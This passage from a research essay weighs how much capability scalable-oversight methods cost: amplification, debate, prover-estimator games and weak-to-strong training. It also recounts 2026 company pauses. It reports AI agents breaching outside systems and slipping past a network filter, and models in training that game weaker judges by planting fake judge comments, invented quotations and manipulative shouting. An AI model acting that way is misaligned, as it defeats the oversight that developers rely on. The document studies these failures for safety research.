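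The objection looked strong in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is close to Hubinger's condition, since Anthropic might use a lead to improve safety but no longer promised to fall behind for it.

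Anthropic and OpenAI were both pausing voluntarily six months after Transformer, a publication about AI, ran its report on the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

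OpenAI then paused again after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), connected the pause with incidents earlier in the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests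 in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

So companies will sometimes give something up for alignment, as OpenAI did with a product launch. But they were reacting to failures that they or outsiders could see. A model that behaved well in every test while pursuing aims of its own would give its developer no comparable reason to stop. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI's decision was partly ordinary quality control, which a company with no interest in alignment might have done too.

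Coordination has been harder than individual restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

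Others were less willing. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had held back a model. On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (September 2026) described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Google, one of the signatories, announced a new flagship model the next day, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026).

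### What a pause costs in capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. On this scale GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. If a two-week pause sets a company back by exactly two weeks, it costs

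$$15 \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

According to Epoch's figures, the median time a model spends at the top is about seven weeks, during which the frontier moves by about 2 points. A company with a typical lead could therefore pause for two weeks and still be about five weeks ahead. A lasting slowdown would set a company back more. If safety work made it progress 10% more slowly than its rivals, it would fall behind by another 1.5 points, or about five weeks, every year.

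The calculation leaves out several things. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, and researchers could do other work in the meantime, so the real delay may have been shorter than two weeks. It may also have been longer, because companies use their current models to help build the next ones, and they can't use a model that is switched off. The index jumps when companies release models, so a short delay doesn't affect a company's position unless a rival releases a model in the meantime. If a rival is ten days behind, the delay loses the company first place. Half of all leaders are overtaken in less than seven weeks anyway. The index also measures only benchmark performance, not the customers a company may permanently lose by missing a launch.

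The length of the pause matters most, and OpenAI's September pause had no end date. If each day of the pause set the company back a day, a typical seven-week lead would be gone by mid-November.

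## Whether an overseer's reach limits what the trained system can do

Using a lead to train under oversight is worthwhile only if the overseen system can eventually do the work. A directly trained network may be able to learn things that no overseen process could teach it, however long the developers continued. The 2018 experiment did not settle this, because the researchers picked five problems they already knew how to divide.

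### What an endless tree of people could do

The natural place to look for a ceiling is HCH, the endless tree of consultations that imitation-based amplification approaches. Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) by imagining a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

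If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. But suppose he wants to prove a conjecture and sees that it would follow from three lemmas. He asks a copy to prove each one. The copy who gets the first lemma needs three smaller results, so he asks other copies for those, and this continues until a copy gets a question he can answer by himself. Each copy then passes his answer back to the one who asked. This works only if the questions keep getting smaller. If they lead back to an earlier question, the definition allows more than one solution, and some could be bad. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that ruling out such solutions would take work.

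Optimists claim that some humans, given enough time and delegation, could solve any problem that matters. Hubinger pointed out that this only has to be true of the people from whom developers would collect data, not of an arbitrary person without training. The assumption that hard thinking can be split into small pieces and delegated is known as the factored cognition hypothesis.

The commenter who imagined the brainwashing answer also asked what a limited tree could do if it had ten levels and each person could ask ten questions and think for one day. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if its members could pass around references to text they hadn't read. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that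 one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Yudkowsky's objection about assistants who reach algebra by evening is similar.

Christiano didn't expect imitation to match direct training. In a real system, a learning algorithm would have to predict what Hugh would say after consulting the system. The system can't be more capable than that algorithm, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably be less capable. He thought a system that instead maximises Hugh's evaluation of its answers could probably match its underlying algorithm. He also thought a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

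### Work that may not divide

Hubinger worried that amplification will fall short if the hardest problems require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. An unlimited tree could get round this by trying every possible answer. If a proof is 200 symbols long and uses an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{340}$ candidates, and HCH could give each one to a different copy of Hugh to check. It would find the proof without anyone having an insight. No real tree could do this. So if people can recognise the right answer when they see it, a lack of insight limits what developers can achieve in practice but not what HCH can do in principle.

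Other tasks seem to need one mind that holds all the material at once. Suppose a novelist asks whether the rest of a 400-page book justifies its ending. Hugh can give ten pages to each of forty copies and read their summaries, but the answer may depend on a change of tone that none of the copies mentions. He can ask follow-up questions, but only if he knows what to ask about. Checking a machine with 1,000 parts may be easier, even if any two parts can interfere with each other, because the copies can check the 499,500 pairs one at a time.

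Skill that nobody can put into words is probably the most serious difficulty. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguished between what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning and what it knows by generalising from data. They argued that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks and that experience has taught the expert to trust. Neural networks also learn from data, and may form concepts that people can't grasp quickly, or at all. A system that has to reason in steps people can follow couldn't use those concepts.

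An overseer who can't follow a system's reasoning can sometimes judge a skill by its record instead. If a network's warnings from chest X-rays have been right for 98% of the patients whose later history doctors know, she can approve of the warnings without following how the network reached them. This preserves performance, although a good record doesn't show what the network's goals are. Where there is no record, as in city planning, there is no data for training directly on results either. The overseen system is at the clearest disadvantage when results are easy to measure, the reasoning is impossible to explain, and the overseer insists on an explanation.

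### The theory-practice gap

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the 2018 experiment, suggested separating two shortfalls. One is how far an alignment method would fall short of the unaligned benchmark even at its theoretical best. The other, which he called the theory-practice gap, is how far developers would fall short of that theoretical best in practice.

Suppose the benchmark solves 90 problems out of 100, a perfect version of some method would solve 80, and the version a company can build solves 55. Better raters and cleaner data can recover some of the 25 problems in the theory-practice gap, but recovering the other 10 would take a different method.

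Shlegeris thought that current methods fell short even in theory, because they make systems think in ways people can understand when other ways might work better. He attributed the gap between theory and practice to trouble with human feedback, training setups that don't fit the recursive structure, and questions that are too hard to compute. Some readers objected that the last two limit the method itself and so should count as shortfalls in theory. The boundary is blurry, but the distinction helps explain why researchers disagree about priorities. Those who think models will keep behaving well in cases nobody can evaluate see mostly practical work left to do, while those who think amplified humans are weak see little point in that work, because even a perfect version of the method wouldn't match AI trained without oversight.

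Shlegeris estimated a roughly 30% chance that, before artificial general intelligence arrives, someone would find a scheme that clearly solves most of these problems.

### What a judge could settle if the players were perfect

Researchers have studied the theoretical limit with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They asked which problems this program could judge correctly if both debaters played perfectly.

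Debate can let a judge settle questions he couldn't work through himself, because one line of argument can stand in for a huge number of others. In a board game that always lasts 100 moves, with 30 choices at each move, there are about $10^{148}$ possible games, so the judge can't work out who should win. But if one debater plays white and the other plays black, both perfectly, he only has to watch a single game and look at the final position.

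Hubinger used results of this kind in his May 2020 overview, reporting that debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question earlier copies of its opponent, reaches the complexity class NEXP, while approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach only NP. He took this as a sign that debate might be significantly more performance-competitive, but warned that the difference might be very small in practice.

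He revised the comparison within two months. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he proved that both forms of amplification reach at least PSPACE, and in a July 2020 follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised that lower bound to EXP. The table gives the later list without a proposal based on prediction markets. Each class contains the ones above it.

| Class | What it contains | What reaches it with perfect players |
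|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| NP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as finding a timetable without clashes | |
| PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time | HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
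| NEXP | Problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program is sure to answer eventually | HCH with references to text of any length |

The 2020 argument for preferring debate therefore fails. Plain amplification is one class below debate with cross-examination, but moves above it if Hugh and his copies can pass references to text too long to read. These results are all lower bounds, so any of the methods might reach further.

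The proof for plain HCH is simple. Suppose Hugh wants to know what a program will output after $2^{100}$ steps. He asks a copy what state the program is in at that step. The copy asks three questions about the step before. The first is what state the program was in and which symbol it was reading, and the other two are which symbols lay to the left and to the right. The copy then applies the program's rule once and reports the result. Every other copy does the same, back to the program's start. Writing down $2^{100}$ takes only 31 digits, so every question is short and every copy has a minute's work.

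But nobody in this tree understands what the program is for, which is the case Yudkowsky worried about. The proof shows that short questions and answers don't by themselves limit what HCH can compute, but not that the copies' good intentions would influence the result.

In the discussion of Hubinger's first post, one commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so proofs about perfect players don't show whether real systems are safe. Another replied that it's still useful to know what would happen with perfect training, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if someone has proved it works under ideal conditions. The second commenter also objected to treating humans as polynomial-time programs, because a person can solve a tiny instance of a problem that is hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is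 in P.

More recent theory suggests that the judge's attention isn't the bottleneck either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Her opponent, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation with $s$ operations, the judge needs at most

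$$\log_2(s) + 3 \text{ bits}$$

For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the place Bob is pointing to and 3 are the values there. A billion operations need only 33 bits. The result assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the mistake.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say which step contained the error.

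They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows it isn't prime. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick some number $X$ and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. She can only say there is an error somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her correct proof.

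Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The debater would keep adding plausible subclaims, each with about a 50% chance of being true if the final answer were wrong. After ten subclaims, an argument for a wrong answer would contain five false ones on average, and the debater wouldn't know which ones they were.

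No obvious feature distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and a single error can ruin them. Barnes and Christiano mapped one honest argument as a tree, and less than half of it had about 30 nodes. The debaters' largest disagreement at the bottom of the tree was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to pick the right side.

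Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge checks 100 at random. If a single bad step makes the conclusion false, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. If it takes at least 1,000 bad steps to make the conclusion false, the judge will almost certainly find one whenever the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might let people trust only arguments that can tolerate many bad steps like this, or that are small compared with the computation used in training. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind, and that iterated amplification might have the same limit. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the class of problems debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins and occasionally be wrong.

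### Debates between limited players

One way to oversee work that is too long for people to check in full is to have the model write out its reasoning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. One misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every contract in training would be too expensive. In the paper's scheme, the model writes the contract along with a full argument for it, a second model points to a flaw, and a human judges only that part. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the contract is.

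Their first theorem covers a task that takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory. Ignoring constant factors, each debater needs about $T \log T$ steps and the judge's program needs about $S \log T$ steps. An honest debater can win within that limit even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, so the honest side no longer needs unlimited power itself. Other theorems cover inconsistent human judges and models that propose their own solutions.

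The limitation is that the full argument must exist in a form that careful people could have checked. This excludes skills that nobody can put into words, and it can make arguments very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but infeasibly long in a form a human can judge. For instance, if the length of the human version grew as the cube of the AI version's, 10,000 steps would become a trillion.

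Competition between two models matters in this theory because human judgment is a black box. Classic theorems show that a weak judge can check the work of a single powerful machine, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the best-known of these theorems fail when the work depends on answers from a source the judge can only query. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops ways for a single model to prove its claims to the judge in such cases.

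The other solution is to change the game so that obfuscation doesn't help a player win. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two players different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last and smallest claim. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's errors, but only when she gets their direction right.

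Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't find a probability that is badly wrong, so she earns little. If she defends a subclaim the same way, Bob's error shrinks to about 1%. To win, Alice has to find the flaw, which was Bob's task in the older game.

This protects against false arguments, but true arguments now have to meet a condition called stability. An argument is stable with constant $\rho$ if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of error whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of error. For example, if 40 of the 60 drug trials in a review found that the drug works, critics would have to overturn 10 of those 40 to remove the majority. The conclusion is therefore wrong at most four times as often as each trial is, so $\rho = 4$.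 If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, $\rho = 100$.

Suppose the argument has $d$ levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to divide the problem, she can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions she answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

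where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Developers can therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. These guarantees come from a version dated July 2026. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error.

The bounds on effort are less encouraging. If an argument is a chain of a million steps that must all be right, halving it repeatedly until each piece is one step takes 20 levels with $\rho = 2$. Honesty then guarantees Alice a reward of only about one in two million, and $\eta$ has to be smaller still. Bob's effort grows as $1/\eta^2$, which is then more than four trillion, so checking all million steps would take less work. The saving appears only when an argument is very stable compared with the number of subclaims at each level.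 Bob's bound also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. These are upper limits on Bob's effort, and a trained estimator might do far better.

The protocol rejects a true claim if only fragile arguments support it. This failure is safe, but it limits performance, because a directly trained system can act on fragile arguments and will often be right.

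### Experiments with dividing work

No one can tell from theory how much real work divides into pieces that people can handle. Ought, a nonprofit research group, tried to find out around 2019 by having people solve problems together while each saw only part of the work. In one experiment, programmers worked on puzzles in relays, each spending about ten minutes before leaving notes for the next. The studies were small and didn't settle whether the approach extends to hard problems.

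OpenAI tried a larger task in 2021, when it trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People could give feedback on each step without reading the book, so supervision took much less work. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. A 2021 model would have written weak summaries anyway, so the result doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from dividing the task.

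Dividing a task can also make very long work reliable. In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant described MAKER, a system that solved a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gave each move to a separate model call, used voting to remove errors, and made no mistakes. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and each call needed only the current position and the previous move. The experiment shows that models can carry out a very long known plan in small steps, but not that they can find the plan themselves.

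Work seems to divide well when each piece needs little context and has a short answer, and someone already knows how the pieces fit together. Checking software often has these features. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a program, in which the reviewing model flags a function as returning the wrong value. The two models narrow the dispute to a library call, and then to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change. Contracts and reviews of published studies have a similar structure. Work divides badly when the pieces change one another's meaning, as in a novel, or when nobody knows what the pieces are until the problem is nearly solved, as in much original research.

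## How much performance is lost when a weaker judge trains a stronger model

An overseer may misjudge a question they could in principle settle, and a model trained on their judgments may learn the mistakes. Researchers measure the resulting loss in performance on tasks with known answers. They hide the answers from the overseer, train one copy of a model on the overseer's judgments and another on the answers, and compare the two. They usually use a small language model as the overseer, because it works quickly and they can choose how much weaker it is than the model it trains.

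### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a baseline and a stronger reference system that a method closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline solves 60% of problems, the reference 80% and the method 70%, the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 100% means the method matches the reference, and a PGR of 0% means it does no better than the baseline.

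PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap. Recovering half the gap in this example leaves the model 10 points short, but it would leave the model 1 point short if the baseline had solved 78%.

Studies also use different baselines to calculate performance gap recovered (PGR). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the weak supervisor's own score. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the score of the strong model after a weak judge has trained it without debate. A strong model usually outscores the weak judge that trained it, so the second baseline is usually higher and gives the same final model a lower PGR.

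### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether a strong model would copy a weak teacher's mistakes or do better than its teacher. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, sometimes incorrectly. A larger model learned from those labels. To find out how well the larger model could perform, they also trained it separately on correct answers. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

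| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a teacher at GPT-2's level | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when student and teacher were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
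| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels |

The strong models almost always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. Burns and colleagues attributed this to what the strong model had already learned in pretraining. A pretrained model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to indicate the right task.

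A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly copies every mistake and recovers none of the performance gap. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. The confidence reward reduced the problem by reinforcing the student's confident answers even when they differed from the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

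The students did worst at predicting which reply people prefer, where they recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. This result matters most for competitiveness because reward models in RLHF are trained to make this prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Even the better results may be too optimistic. The strong models were pretrained on a lot of competent human writing about similar tasks, so their abilities may have been easy to draw out. Superhuman abilities won't appear in the pretraining text in the same way. Future models will also be very good at predicting people, so they may imitate a human overseer's errors more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

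Later theory helps explain the students' success. According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its misfit with its teacher, meaning how much it still disagrees with the teacher's labels after training. On yes-or-no questions, this can hold only if nearly every disagreement corrects a mistake, because the student loses accuracy whenever it disagrees with a correct label. Where the relation holds, developers can estimate the gain by measuring disagreement, without knowing any answers. But a textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), still described substantial weak-to-strong generalisation as a challenging goal.

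In all these experiments, the student learned from a fixed set of labels. Reinforcement learning requires more of the judge, because the model can try many answers and find the ones the judge wrongly rewards.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this case in August 2026 by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that score but soon exceeded it.

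In the simplest version, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The model's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic writes a short attack on the solution before the judge votes. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The same network acts as both solver and critic, with different instructions for each. Kenton and colleagues also trained a model by RLVR, using a program that compared its answers with the known ones. In the other two versions, they used the known answers only to measure results.

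| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. If the baseline were the judge's own 66.7%, closer to the choice of Burns and colleagues, the judge alone would have recovered 56% of the gap and debate 76%. It's easier to compare the mistakes. At their peaks, the model trained by debate got about 25 problems in 100 wrong, and the model trained on known answers got about 23 wrong.

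The 45% is uncertain because the reference is a single training run. If the reference's true accuracy were at the lower end of the interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics understate the uncertainty, because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

The studies of refusal training left open whether an overseer can teach a model mathematics the overseer doesn't know, and this experiment bears on that question. The judge would have failed a third of the problems, but with the critic's help it trained a model that failed only a quarter. The model may already have had much of the ability it needed, as the student models did in the study by Burns and colleagues, but bringing that ability out did not require a judge that could solve all the problems.

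### After the peak

The peak figures overstate how well the judge working alone would do in practice, because a developer without the answers couldn't tell when training had reached its peak. After the peak, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

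With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues considered this stability more important in practice than the extra two points. It lets a developer who can't check a task train on it for a long time without losing the model's earlier gains.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why models learn to fool a judge so readily. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, models trained on known answers did worse on new problems, but models trained only by the judge still learned to get higher rewards on new problems. A trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, whereas a mathematical method may not. A few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore spoil training on all the others.

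Other remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. In preliminary tests, adding a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone.

The reward also led models to disregard their instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers learned to ignore this and reached a similar peak performance. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that had acquired a bad goal in training might not give it up so easily.

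### What the critic costs

To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, but they don't report a figure for the overall slowdown. It can't be calculated from these two settings, because a quarter of the learning rate doesn't necessarily mean four times as many steps. Separate networks for the solver and critic would prevent them from interfering with each other's learning but would double the memory needed.

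Training a model through debate doesn't increase the compute needed to run it afterward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper that they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, its attacks grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long replies. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The limit might do little harm on school competition problems, but much more on a long proof or a large program.

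Even with the limit, critics did not argue very fairly. They pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but they also quibbled about the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who must make the strongest case whatever the truth, and say they mostly don't mind if it lies as long as the solver learns to answer correctly. They object to the capital letters and the demands for a guilty verdict, which looked to them like attempts to manipulate the judge.

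Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool this judge even sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, so that accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. The solver's reply made no difference with the normal judge. Critics could also fool the weakened judge more easily, and they invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem.

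The difficulty of convincing the judge may also limit what debate can achieve. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded critics using the known answers. The critics learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but were slow to learn how to convince the judge. So critics may have detected errors that never affected the solver's reward. Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate leads to lower accuracy than training with known answers, but if this is the reason, a better judge would close more of the gap.

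### Critics that fool the judge

*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a more worrying result. The solver and critic were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training by debate produced more accurate solutions than training by the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on known answers. The judge also got much worse. After about 50 steps of training on the longer version of the game, it was rejecting more and more correct solutions.

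The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language. In the longer game, it first agreed that a solution looked right, then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which let the critic speak last and gave it no incentive to be honest.

A judge that rejects most correct answers can still improve the solver, because the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers then receive four times as much reward on average, so training makes them more common. Debate can therefore improve the solver while making the judge less accurate. Training fails only when the judge accepts wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

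Wells and colleagues call their results signs of life. They used one random seed and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison. A run cost about $250, so other groups can afford to repeat it. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the solver exposes a false criticism, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these changes would work or only lead to subtler tricks.

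Changing the game more thoroughly hasn't yet solved the problem either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover–estimator game with rewards that closely followed the theory, and they present their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

### When a critic helps the judge

Debate training can work only if the critic improves the judge's verdicts at least some of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this without training any models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model answered programming problems or grid puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its answer and there is no critic. They scored the judge on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

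| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, which could be chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, which could be chance |

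In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the criticism instead of checking it. The judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

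These findings fit what Kenton and colleagues saw with critics that knew the truth but couldn't persuade the judge. They also give developers an easy test to run before they commit to training, which is to measure, on problems with known answers, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what it reads. The rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account from June 2026, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge. In the discussion of that post, the researchers acknowledged that a critic from the same family as the judge might miss the same errors, and planned to try critics from other families.

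Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer does more damage in training than failing to reward a right one, which only withholds encouragement, because it teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable.

### Larger gaps between overseer and model

In most of these experiments the judge was only moderately weaker than the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens when the gap grows. They had language models of many strengths play four games, in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. They described each side's skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats a deceiver rated $E_H$ with probability

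$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

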